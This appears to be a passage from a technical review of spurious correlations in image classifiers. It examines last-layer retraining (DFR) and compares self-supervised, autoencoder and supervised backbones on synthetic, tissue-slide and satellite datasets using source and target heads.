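If the main fault lies in the head, replacing the head should fix most of it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they call Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

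1. Train a network on the biased data in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard its classification layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out images with known groups. Keep all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
4. Run these images through the backbone and fit a logistic regression to the resulting vectors. A penalty on the size of the weights encourages the new head to drop entries it doesn't need.
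5. Repeat the fit on ten different balanced samples and average the weights.

They compared DFR with ordinary training and with group DRO, the method Sagawa and colleagues proposed alongside Waterbirds. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set and trains the entire network to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group. The comparison used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1% of the training images show blond men.

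| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

A new linear layer raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, about as much as retraining the whole network with group DRO did. Average accuracy, weighted by the training mix of groups, fell by about four points on both datasets.

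The images in step 3 must be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly worse results when they reused training images for the head, probably because the network has already fitted the rare training images, some by memorising them, so they no longer expose the head's mistakes.

Retraining only the classifier head can't always change a network's behavior as much as training the whole network. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture more than by shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave such a network images with conflicting shape and texture, it classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the head on images with the original texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

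### Ordinary supervised features against specialised training

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to test whether specialised methods improve the representation or only the head. With their original heads, an ordinary network reached 68.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and group DRO reached 90.6%. With heads retrained on balanced data, the ordinary network reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across four image and two text datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had new heads. New heads also barely improved the best group DRO models, whose last layers were already close to optimal.

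This is strong evidence against judging a supervised backbone by its source head. Results also vary less between papers when the head is trained on balanced data. After ordinary training of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, Izmailov and colleagues 68.8%, and Kirichenko and colleagues 74.9%. After retraining the head on balanced data with DFR, Izmailov and colleagues got 91.1% and Kirichenko and colleagues got 92.9%.

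Izmailov and colleagues also measured how much ImageNet pretraining contributes. They fitted a balanced head to an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that had not been trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2%. Training the backbone on Waterbirds as well raised this only to 92.9%, so they advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. For CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, training the backbone on the dataset in question helped more.

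Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, from random weights instead of ImageNet weights. DFR then raised accuracy on the Waterbirds minority groups from 67.4% to 73.3%, a gain of about 6 points, compared with 18 in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different networks and measures, but the smaller gain suggests that a backbone trained only on the biased images gives a balanced head far fewer useful features.

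Izmailov and colleagues also trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that worst-group accuracy with a balanced head rose roughly linearly with average accuracy. A pretraining method could therefore look more robust only because it produces a more accurate backbone. Taori and colleagues designed their fitted trend to separate robustness from accuracy, but Shi and colleagues' b and s don't separate them.

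### Where the improvement comes from

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer helped minority groups even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training set. They called this a "free lunch". In 2025, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues revisited the claim and concluded that the gains came mainly from better-balanced data.

They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples between 0.05 and 1, separately for the network's training data and the head's, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining the head improved results significantly only when its data were better balanced than the network's. A head trained at a given ratio performed much like a whole network trained at that ratio. The earlier gain on Waterbirds occurred because its standard validation set is better balanced than its training set.

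The correction doesn't affect the DFR results, because DFR deliberately balances its data. But it means that a held-out set drawn from the biased distribution won't repair a source head. Equal groups aren't always best, since worst-group accuracy on a dataset of sentence pairs fell as the groups approached equal size.

### Using more than the last layer

DFR uses only the backbone's final output, but the network may discard useful information before that point. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky extended the method to all layers in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024). They joined the features from every layer into one vector and fitted a linear head to group-balanced data, with a penalty that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features. They then kept the highest-scoring features and trained a new head on those, again with balanced data.

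Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, it rose from 67.3% to 69.7%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from the later layers. These results are therefore only modest evidence that standard DFR misses a lot of usable information.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, found a larger effect with heads trained on source data. Moving the head from the last layer of the backbone to the best earlier one raised worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA. But when the heads were trained on target data, the last two layers on Waterbirds were almost equal, at 93.9% and 94.0%. The last layer still contained the information about the bird, but a head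 trained on biased data used it less well there than at the earlier layer. The bias of a linear head therefore depends on where it is attached as well as on how the backbone was trained.

Uselis and Oh still used labelled validation data from the shifted distribution to choose the layer, so their source heads depended partly on that data. Using shifted data for such choices may also explain an apparent conflict with Hill and colleagues. Uselis and Oh found that refitting the last layer to the original training data improved worst-group accuracy, but they had used the shifted validation data to choose the training settings.

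A balanced head can also keep using the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*) concluded from medical data that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Chew and Wang offer an explanation for convolutional networks, which usually average each feature over all positions in the image just before the head. If one feature responds to the bird in one place and the water in another, averaging mixes the two responses, and no choice of head weights can fully separate them.

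They measured the mixing on images that join a handwritten digit, the spurious feature, to a photograph that determines the label. They replaced one half of the image at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total effect with the original head, 81.6% after DFR and 95.6% in a network trained without the correlation. Replacing the average over positions with a trainable weighting raised the figure to 95.2%. Accuracy on the Waterbirds minority groups rose much less, from 73.3% to 74.6%. Low accuracy with a linear head on the last layer therefore doesn't prove that the backbone lacks the core feature.

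### The cost of a better head

Target and balanced heads need labelled images in which the correlation is weaker or absent. A balanced head also needs a group label for each image, and the smallest group limits how many images it can use. Shi and colleagues trained their target heads for hospital and satellite images on 10% of the original test data and measured accuracy on the other 90%. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all competing methods already use group-labelled data to choose their settings, and argue that anyone who has such data should train on it.

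That is reasonable advice for someone who has the data, but it changes what the results mean. Accuracy with a target or balanced head measures what a linear classifier can extract from the representation, not how a system trained only on biased data would perform. These two measures can rank backbones differently. Suppose one backbone reaches 85% with a target head and has a b of 35, while another reaches 75% and has a b of 5. With source heads, the first reaches 50% and the second reaches 70%, so someone with only the biased data would do better with the second.

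## Synthetic images: from no correlation to complete correlation

Researchers can rarely change the background of a photograph without changing anything else. With synthetic images, they can produce the core and spurious features separately, join them, and set the correlation strength r exactly. Shi and colleagues made their most controlled comparison on two synthetic datasets, and first released it in *How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?* (Shi, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2022). At complete correlation, their self-supervised backbones kept far more of the core feature than the supervised one did. But this advantage appears only when the linear head learns from labelled images without the correlation. When the head learns from the same correlated images as the backbone, SimCLR does no better than supervised learning.

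### How the experiments worked

Shi and colleagues compared three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam), four autoencoders (plain, VAE, β-VAE and IWAE) and ordinary supervised learning. For the synthetic images they used small convolutional networks and ran each method with five random seeds. Each run had four steps:

1. Train the backbone on correlated images. Only the supervised method uses the labels.
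2. Freeze the backbone's weights.
3. Train a source head on the same correlated images, and a target head on images that pair the two features at random.
4. Test both heads on new, randomly paired images.

Both heads receive the same representation, so any difference between their scores comes from the data each head was trained on. Random pairing makes all the groups roughly equal in size, so the target head in these experiments is effectively a balanced head.

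### Digits joined to photographs

The first dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, comes from Shah and colleagues. Each image is 64 pixels tall and 32 wide. One half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard digit dataset, and the other shows an object from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The digit is the spurious feature and the object is the core feature. In Shi and colleagues' version, every 0 in the training data appears with a car and every 1 with a plane, so r = 1.

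With target heads, the backbones gave these accuracies on the object:

| Backbone | Object accuracy, target head |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised, average | 86.1% |
| Autoencoders, average | 79.9% |
| Supervised | 51.5% |
| Random guessing | 50% |

A linear head could recover the digit almost perfectly from every backbone, but almost nothing about the object from the supervised backbone.

Shah and colleagues trained four supervised networks much larger than the small one, including a ResNet-50, on their original dataset, and all four also relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the photographs between test images left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when it had to classify the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues studied the networks' predictions but did not test whether a new head could recover the object.

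Their version used trucks instead of planes. Trucks look more like cars, so object accuracies from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### The same backbones with source heads

Shi and colleagues' main tables give target-head accuracy and linear head bias b. Source-head accuracy is therefore

target-head accuracy − b.

For SimCLR, this comes to 50.3% on the object. The first version of the paper states directly that, with the source head, every method was close to chance on the object and close to 100% on the digit. The 35-point gap between the self-supervised and supervised backbones disappears.

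Digit and object agree in half of the randomly paired test images, so a classifier that follows the digit gets that half right and the other half wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. SimCLR's 50.3% therefore doesn't mean that its classifier was guessing. If it got every agreeing image right, it was right on only 0.6% of the conflicting ones, whose combinations were missing from training, since (100 + 0.6)/2 = 50.3. Kirichenko and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy directly for supervised networks on the car-and-truck version, and found that it was 0% at complete correlation.

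A better backbone can't reliably solve this problem, because at r = 1 the labels don't specify the task. "Zero or one" and "car or plane" give the same label to every training image, so the head learns a single rule for both. The two accuracies then limit each other. On an agreeing image, the same answer is right for both tasks. On a conflicting image, each answer is right for exactly one of them. If A is the accuracy on agreeing images, then

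digit accuracy + object accuracy = A + 50%,

which is at most 150%. For a source head to reach 86.1% on the object, it would have to score 63.9% or less on the digit. Nothing in its training data would favour that outcome. Target heads escape the limit because the digit and the object have different labels in randomly paired images, so each task can have its own head.

The source head relied on the digit because the digit separated the training images more cleanly. In the previous section's weight formula, the weight of a feature that always predicts the label correctly grows without limit.

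Shi and colleagues concluded that pretrained models, especially self-supervised ones, "avoid the exploitation of spurious correlations". This is true only of the representation, which keeps the object as well as the digit. A classifier trained on the correlated data still exploits the correlation almost completely. Shi and colleagues note that Robinson and colleagues (2021), who didn't train heads on uncorrelated data, reached the opposite conclusion about contrastive methods. The source-head figures show how the same kind of backbone can lead to both conclusions.

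The target heads also had plenty of training data. For the synthetic datasets, Shi and colleagues built an uncorrelated training set in addition to the correlated one, and they left for future work how few uncorrelated images would be enough. Someone with a large uncorrelated set could train a supervised network on it, but the comparison doesn't include this natural alternative to a self-supervised backbone with a target head.

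### Coloured shapes

The second dataset, CdSprites, contains two-dimensional shapes that vary in size, position and rotation. Shape is the core feature and colour is the spurious one. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced an earlier version with two shapes and several sets of images, each with its own pairing of shapes and colours. Shi and colleagues used three classes of shape and a single adjustable correlation between shape and colour. They left out the β-VAE because it did best with β = 1, which makes it an ordinary VAE.

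At r = 1, the target heads gave the following results.

| Backbone | Shape accuracy, target head | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 91.1% | 57.8 |
| SimCLR | 87.8% | 54.5 |
| SimSiam | 69.2% | 35.9 |
| IWAE | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| VAE | 52.4% | 19.1 |
| Plain autoencoder | 46.1% | 12.8 |
| Supervised | 44.0% | 10.7 |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 0 |

The family averages hide large differences between methods here. BYOL beat SimSiam by 22 points, more than twice the gap between SimSiam and the best autoencoder. The plain autoencoder was only two points ahead of supervised learning, so whether a backbone was trained without labels is a poor predictor of how well it represents shape.

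The differences between the methods again disappear with source heads. SimCLR's accuracy falls from 87.8% to 33.3%, the level of guessing, and the first version of the paper describes the source-head results for shape as trivial across the methods. A classifier that uses only colour would also score 33.3%, because colour and shape match in a third of the randomly coloured test images.

Since the source heads all performed close to chance, the last column of the table is also roughly each method's linear head bias, which is largest for BYOL and smallest for supervised learning. A large bias at complete correlation therefore indicates a useful backbone, even though the word suggests a fault.

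### Weaker correlations

In an appendix, Shi and colleagues trained backbones on CdSprites at r = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, again with uncorrelated data for the target heads. With three classes, these values mean something different from what they mean for two kinds of bird. If the shapes are equally common and the mismatched colours are equally likely, agreement p and correlation r are related by

r = (3p − 1)/2.

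| r | Agreement p | Conflicting images per 1,000 | Supervised | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 500 | near 100% | near 100% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 333 | near 100% | near 100% |
| 0.75 | 83.3% | 167 | near 100% | near 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 44.0% | 69.2–91.1% |

When the correlation is less than complete, self-supervised learning has no advantage over supervised learning. A linear head can classify shape almost perfectly from either kind of backbone. The supervised result fits the earlier argument about cross-entropy, since colour alone cannot predict all the labels when it conflicts with shape in some images.

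It is more surprising that the self-supervised backbones also got worse at r = 1, because these methods never use the labels. SimSiam fell from near 100% to 69.2%. Under complete correlation, each shape always has the same colour, so the images themselves change, and this evidently affects methods that learn only from images. Self-supervised learning still lost less of the core feature than supervised learning did.

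Source heads should also do much better below r = 1 on the supervised and self-supervised backbones, because the correlated labels then favour a core feature that these backbones represent so cleanly.

Autoencoders, by contrast, had low target-head accuracy that didn't depend on the correlation in the backbone's training data, so their difficulty with shape can't come mainly from the spurious feature. Calling them robust would be misleading, since their accuracy was also poor when the correlation was weak.

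Shi and colleagues then varied the correlation in the data used to train and test the head, for the plain autoencoder, BYOL and the supervised network. The autoencoder's accuracy changed with this second correlation but not with the first. This would be expected if the head relied mostly on colour. On test images with r = 0.75, a head that used only colour would classify 83.3% of the shapes correctly.

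### Between r = 0.75 and r = 1

The experiments leave a large gap just where the result changes, and Waterbirds falls inside it.

Kirichenko and colleagues partly filled this gap for supervised learning. They trained a ResNet-20, a small residual network, from random weights on the car-and-truck version of MNIST-CIFAR, with the digit and label agreeing in 95%, 99% or 100% of images. They then froze the network and trained a balanced head on it. At 95% and 99% agreement (r = 0.9 and 0.98), the head's worst-group accuracy almost matched that of a network trained and tested without the digits, but at 100% it was far lower.

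To check whether the network had learned about the objects, Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network on the digits alone and fitted a balanced head to its representation of the joined images. This baseline reached 61.4% on the worst group, although its network had never trained on a car or a truck. Networks trained on the joined images beat the baseline at 95% and 99% agreement. At 100%, they did about the same, so training on the joined images had added little that a linear head could use.

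Complete correlation was less damaging when the two features were more alike. In another dataset, the spurious feature was a 0 or 1 and the core feature was a 7 or 9. At 100% agreement, a balanced head reached 99% on the worst group, compared with about 92% for a network trained only on the 0s and 1s. The supervised network had learned something about the core feature even though the spurious feature alone was enough to predict the labels.

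In these results, the supervised failure occurs very close to r = 1, but Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test self-supervised methods on these images. Neither set of experiments shows whether SimCLR or BYOL has an advantage at 95% or 99% agreement on MNIST-CIFAR, though any advantage would be small if the supervised backbones were already close to the best achievable accuracy.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, give a reason not to treat r = 1 as a universal threshold. They trained networks on strings of 32 binary values. Half of each string contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could read, and the other half a harder feature that needed a more complex network. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but in some cases the network suppressed it in favour of the easy one even when the easy one was less predictive. With only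 256 training examples, the network had little data for learning the harder feature. CdSprites shapes are much easier to tell apart than most objects in photographs, so near-perfect accuracy at r = 0.75 may not carry over to a more difficult core feature.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Even a backbone with random weights preserves some information about the image, so chance is a low standard for judging a backbone. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with images that combined different shapes, textures and colours. A linear classifier using the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, identified colour perfectly, and shape and texture well above chance.

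They then trained the network on images in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. Colour remained almost perfectly readable, but at two of the layers they examined, shape became harder to read than before training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar possibility for a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. The network relied mainly on the digit, longer training didn't help on uncorrelated test images, and there was some evidence that training made the network lose useful random features it started with.

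Shi and colleagues don't report results for untrained backbones. The supervised network's 44.0% on shape is 10.7 points above chance, but the same network with random weights might have scored higher. The plain autoencoder's 46.1% is equally hard to interpret. An untrained baseline would show whether pretraining taught these networks anything about shape or removed information they already contained.

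If supervised training destroys information that random weights preserve, then part of the self-supervised advantage comes from that loss, and only the rest comes from what self-supervised learning adds. The high scores for BYOL and SimCLR probably include a real gain, but the experiments don't measure its size.

Training with labels can also achieve more than the low supervised scores suggest. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* applied its repeated retraining method to MNIST-CIFAR. A linear classifier could predict the photograph's class much better from the middle layers of networks trained in later rounds than from those of networks trained in early rounds. On a more realistic image task, though, combining networks from different rounds worked no better than combining independently trained networks.

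### How the design may have affected the ranking

Shi and colleagues used a standard set of augmentations for all methods, including random crops, blurring and colour changes. They made one exception for each of the two synthetic datasets, and these probably pushed the results in opposite directions.

For MNIST-CIFAR, the digit and the photograph were augmented separately and then joined, so every view contained part of the digit and part of the object. Cropping the joined image instead might have produced some views with only the digit, and a self-supervised method would then have been less likely to learn to represent the object. Separate cropping requires knowing where each feature is, which isn't possible for a large collection of ordinary photographs. The 86.1% average may therefore be higher than self-supervised methods would achieve with normal cropping.

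The CdSprites experiments used only crops and horizontal flips as augmentations. Colour changes were left out so that the experiments could also measure how well the backbones represented colour. SimCLR normally uses colour changes to prevent the model from matching views by colour alone, and without them both views of a shape always had the same colour. This made the task harder for the self-supervised methods, which makes their high scores on shape more impressive. A practitioner who knew that colour was spurious would keep the colour changes and might get better results.

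The networks also differed in size, because Shi and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each method. On MNIST-CIFAR, all the representations had 128 entries, but the first layer had 16 channels in the supervised network, 32 in SimCLR's, 64 in BYOL's and 128 in SimSiam's. The listed layer sizes imply about 190,000 weights in the supervised backbone and about 4.7 million in SimSiam's. Size alone is unlikely to explain the supervised network's failure, because the plain autoencoder and the β-VAE also used 16 channels, and the autoencoders averaged 79.9%.

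On CdSprites, the self-supervised methods did better despite having smaller networks. Their representations had 64 entries, compared with 512 for the supervised network and the autoencoders, and their convolutional layers were half as wide. A smaller representation is a disadvantage because it gives a linear head fewer numbers to work with.

Complete correlation also makes it harder to choose settings. If the validation images have the same correlation as the training images, a network that uses only the spurious feature can get a perfect score, so validation accuracy can't distinguish settings that also preserve the core feature. Shi and colleagues say that most settings gave nearly perfect validation accuracy on CdSprites. For the supervised network on MNIST-CIFAR, the search selected a learning rate of 0.0001, the lowest in a range that went up to 0.5. The self-supervised methods used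 rates of 0.6 or 0.7. Rates for different losses aren't directly comparable, but such a low rate may have limited what the supervised network learned about the photographs.

Kirichenko and colleagues' results make this a reasonable concern. Their supervised networks reached roughly 61% on the worst group at complete correlation, compared with Shi and colleagues' 51.5% average, even though distinguishing cars from trucks should be harder than distinguishing cars from planes. The networks and training procedures differed in many ways, so the learning rate is only one possible cause of the gap. The main finding for supervised learning is still well supported, since Shah and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues found the same reliance on the digit with other networks. The sizes of the advantages for BYOL, SimCLR and the autoencoders are less well supported, because no one appears to have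 published a replication of the full comparison by late 2026.

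## Hospital and satellite images with adjustable correlation

Shi and colleagues used real tissue images from several hospitals and satellite images from several parts of the world. They chose which images went into the training set to control how strongly the hospital or region correlated with the label. When they raised the correlation from r = 0.5 to r = 1, supervised learning lost roughly twice as much accuracy as self-supervised learning on both datasets. Self-supervised learning was already more accurate on the hospital images, and its lead grew. On the satellite images, it went from behind supervised learning to barely ahead of it.

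### Tumour patches from five hospitals

The hospital images come from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for classifiers that must work in new places or at later times, includes a version in which each image is a 96 by 96 pixel patch of a slide. The label records whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. Five hospitals supplied ten slides each. Three provide the training patches, a fourth the patches for choosing settings, and the fifth the test patches. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) lists 302,436 patches for training and 85,054 for testing, with tumour and normal tissue equally common in both sets.

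Laboratories dye tissue before examining it, and differences in dyeing seem to be the main reason slides look different across hospitals. The tumour is the core feature, and the general appearance of a hospital's slides is the spurious one. The benchmark's designers made the test deliberately hard by choosing the hospital whose patches looked the most distinctive, according to *Learning domain-agnostic visual representation for computational pathology using medically-irrelevant style transfer augmentation* (2021).

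The test hospital is absent from training, so a rule such as "slides from hospital 3 show tumours" doesn't apply to it. A classifier that relied entirely on how each hospital's slides look might treat every patch from the new hospital as if it came from hospital 3, or all of them as if they came from hospital 1, and would score 50% either way.

### Satellite images from five regions

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images in 62 categories of building or land use, such as golf courses, prisons and wind farms. The images come from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. The WILDS version trains on images taken before 2013 and tests on images from 2016 onwards, so the classifier must also handle changes from several years of construction. *Suitability Filter* (2025) reports 76,863 training images. Africa has far fewer images than the Americas.

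Shi and colleagues followed the benchmark's scoring rules, which differ between the two datasets. FMoW's score is accuracy in the region where the classifier does worst. Camelyon17's score is average accuracy at the test hospital, so it measures how well a classifier transfers to a new hospital but does not directly measure accuracy on minority groups. FMoW's score is also coarser than strict worst-group accuracy, because it averages over all the categories in a region instead of scoring each of the 310 combinations of region and category separately.

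### Pairing hospitals and regions with labels

The correlation in the original datasets depends on how the images were collected. To get r = 1 on Camelyon17, Shi and colleagues kept only the benign patches from hospitals 1 and 2 and only the malignant patches from hospital 3. On FMoW, they assigned each category to one region and discarded its images from everywhere else. For example, wind farms came only from Asia, barns from Europe, dams from Africa, golf courses from the Americas and lighthouses from Oceania. They looked for pairings that kept each category's share of the data fairly stable.

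The r = 0 and r = 0.5 versions of each dataset include images that break the pairing. Images were then removed at random until each version was as small as the r = 1 version. All three adjusted versions therefore have the same number of images, so dataset size can't explain differences between them.

The original datasets are larger than the adjusted versions, probably much larger for FMoW. Each FMoW region received 11 to 14 of the 62 categories. If the categories were equally common in every region, this pairing would keep about 14,000 to 17,000 of the 76,863 images (18% to 23%). A fall in accuracy from the original data to an adjusted version could therefore come from the stronger correlation, the smaller dataset or both.

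When the correlation is complete (r = 1), the hospital determines the label on Camelyon17, so a supervised network can reach its lowest loss without learning anything about tumours. On FMoW, the region only narrows down the label. With 62 equally common categories, the label would have log₂ 62, or about 5.95, bits of uncertainty, and knowing the region would still leave about 3.6 bits. The network can remove the rest only by learning to tell apart categories such as wind farms and police stations, so cross-entropy still rewards it for learning a good deal about land use.

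At r = 1, every malignant training patch comes from the ten slides at hospital 3, and every golf course is American. The backbone is therefore trained on less variety within each label as well as a stronger spurious feature, a problem that would remain in any experiment of this kind. Some of the damage at r = 1 may come from the lack of variety, which could affect even methods that never use the labels.

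### Accuracy with target heads

All the backbones were DenseNet-121, a standard 121-layer network. Shi and colleagues trained and froze them as in the synthetic experiments. For Camelyon17, they trained the target head on about 8,500 patches from the test hospital and repeated the test with ten different splits. Because these patches all come from one hospital, the head can't use the hospital to predict the label.

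These are the average target-head accuracies for each family of methods.

| Dataset and backbone | Original data | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, self-supervised | 89.8% | 85.7% | 80.9% |
| Camelyon17, autoencoders | 86.9% | 86.3% | 83.1% |
| Camelyon17, supervised | 86.8% | 81.5% | 73.4% |
| FMoW worst region, self-supervised | 29.6% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| FMoW worst region, autoencoders | 22.8% | 20.5% | 18.3% |
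| FMoW worst region, supervised | 35.6% | 32.3% | 25.7% |

The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because those datasets are the same size. On Camelyon17, supervised learning lost 8.1 points between r = 0.5 and r = 1, self-supervised learning lost 4.8 and the autoencoders lost 3.2. On FMoW, the losses were 6.6, 3.1 and 2.2 points. The order is the same on both datasets, which is good evidence that strong correlation harms supervised backbones more than the other two.

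Whether a self-supervised backbone is the better choice also depends on how each method performs on the original data. On Camelyon17, self-supervised learning was ahead of supervised learning by 3.0 points on the original data, 4.2 at r = 0.5 and 7.5 at r = 1. On FMoW, it was behind by 6.0 points on the original data and 2.3 at r = 0.5, and ahead by only 1.2 at r = 1. The autoencoders remained behind supervised learning on FMoW even at r = 1.

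Shi and colleagues report a 10-point gap at r = 1 on Camelyon17 in their text, but in their table self-supervised learning leads supervised learning by only 7.5 points. The autoencoders lead supervised learning by 9.7 points, which is closer to the figure in the text.

They also plotted results for r = 0, but in a chart without numbers. Comparing r = 0 with r = 0.5 would isolate the effect of a moderate correlation. The original dataset is a poor substitute for r = 0 because of its size, so the 5.3 points that supervised learning lost between the original Camelyon17 and r = 0.5 can't all be attributed to the spurious feature. On the coloured shapes, supervised backbones were still close to 100% at r = 0.75. A decline at r = 0.5 on real tissue would suggest that moderate correlations matter more when the core feature is hard to learn, but the table alone doesn't establish this.

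### BYOL's fall and the spread between methods

At r = 1 on Camelyon17, BYOL reached 74.8%, only 1.4 points above supervised learning. The self-supervised average was 80.9%, so SimCLR and SimSiam must have averaged about 84%. BYOL lost about 15 points from its 89.9% on the original data, while supervised learning lost 13.4. BYOL had been the best method on the coloured shapes at complete correlation.

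This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that self-supervised objectives protect the core feature. BYOL and SimSiam are both non-contrastive, and Shi and colleagues trained them on Camelyon17 with the same learning rate, optimiser and schedule. They chose their settings on the original data and reused them on the adjusted versions, so BYOL might recover with new settings. Even so, someone choosing a method for a strongly correlated dataset couldn't rely on the average across self-supervised methods.

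BYOL's low score is also why autoencoders lead at r = 1. The autoencoders' average of 83.1% is slightly below the average for SimCLR and SimSiam.

The first version of the paper gives individual results for the original Camelyon17, with standard deviations over ten random seeds. The last column is the linear head bias b.

| Backbone | Source head | Target head | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 84.0% ± 3.4 | 92.7% ± 1.7 | 8.7 |
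| BYOL | 79.2% ± 4.1 | 89.9% ± 2.0 | 10.7 |
| SimSiam | 77.2% ± 6.9 | 86.7% ± 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Plain autoencoder | 63.0% ± 3.9 | 84.3% ± 2.3 | 21.3 |
| VAE | 69.9% ± 3.6 | 88.1% ± 2.1 | 18.2 |
| IWAE | 69.3% ± 7.9 | 88.1% ± 0.9 | 18.8 |
| β-VAE | 72.9% ± 7.9 | 87.1% ± 4.4 | 14.2 |
| Supervised | 80.1% ± 3.1 | 86.8% ± 2.1 | 6.7 |

With target heads, SimCLR beats supervised learning by 5.9 points, much more than the variation between seeds. SimSiam does no better than supervised learning, and two of the autoencoders beat it by about a point. The self-supervised family's 3-point advantage on the original data therefore comes from SimCLR and BYOL.

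### What happens with source heads

On the original Camelyon17, self-supervised learning loses its advantage over supervised learning when the head is trained on data from the three training hospitals. The three self-supervised methods average 80.1%, the same as supervised learning, while the autoencoders average 68.8%. A hospital that used one of these classifiers without labelling its own slides would, on average, do no better with self-supervised pretraining than with supervised pretraining.

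Training a target head on a labelled sample improved accuracy for every method, by 13.5 points on average, far more than the difference between self-supervised and supervised backbones. Some of that gain may come only from adjusting to the look of the new hospital's slides. The test patches come from only ten slides, so a random tenth of them would include tissue from the same slides as the rest. Accuracy might be lower on slides not used to train the head, even from the same hospital.

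The published version of the paper implies that the VAE's source-head accuracy on the original Camelyon17 (its target-head accuracy minus b) is about 49%, which is no better than guessing. The figure was 69.9% in the first version, although the target-head averages for all three families are the same in both versions. The VAE's source-head accuracy is therefore uncertain by about 20 points. Even 69.9% is 10 points below the supervised network, so the practical conclusion is the same with either figure.

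If the lower figure is right, the VAE has a usable backbone, but the head weights that work at the three training hospitals fail completely at the new one. The backbone's representation contains enough information for a linear classifier to identify tumours in 88% of patches from the new hospital.

According to the first version, supervised learning with a source head lost 22 points at r = 1, which puts it at about 58%, while the autoencoders lost almost nothing. That would leave the autoencoders near 69%, ahead of supervised learning even without labels from the test hospital. On MNIST-CIFAR, every method with a source head was close to chance on the object at r = 1. The results may differ because of the test images. A digit looks the same in training and testing, so a head that uses it gets every conflicting image wrong. The fifth hospital doesn't look exactly like any of the other three,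 so the spurious feature no longer gives a consistent answer, and some of the information about tumours can affect the prediction. However, the VAE's figures conflict, which makes the autoencoders' result less certain.

### Shift sensitivity on FMoW

On the original FMoW, shift sensitivity s was 37.7 for supervised learning and 9.1 for self-supervised learning. By this measure, self-supervised backbones look about four times as robust. Adding s to target-head accuracy recovers the accuracy on the training distribution:

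| Backbone | Training distribution, source head | Test, target head | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 73.3% | 35.6% | 37.7 |
| Self-supervised | 38.7% | 29.6% | 9.1 |

The supervised network was almost twice as accurate before the shift and still 6 points more accurate after it. Its accuracy fell further mainly because it started much higher.

The FMoW figures support Shi and colleagues' point that accuracy is more predictable when s is small. A user who measured 73% and then got 36% would have been badly misled, while a fall from 39% to 30% is easier to plan for. But the user could also avoid this by testing the supervised network on a few recent images, and the target head already needs labelled images from the test distribution. Given such images, the supervised backbone would have been the better choice on the original data.

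The target head also had much less training data than the source head, which learned its 62 categories from the full training set. The target head was trained on only a tenth of the test images. Some of the 37.7 points may come from it having too few examples per category, which would make the backbone look more sensitive to the shift than it is.

The low starting point for self-supervised learning may be partly due to training. Shi and colleagues kept the benchmark's batch size of 32 for every method. With 32 images, SimCLR picks a view's partner from 63 candidates, which needs at most 6 bits of information, compared with 13 bits for a batch of 4,096. For FMoW, they also selected a learning rate of 0.0005 for SimCLR and SimSiam, 200 times lower than on Camelyon17, and trained for no more than 60 passes through the data. These backbones may well have been undertrained. If so, longer training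 with larger batches would raise their accuracy, but could also raise s.

### Augmentations and the choice of settings

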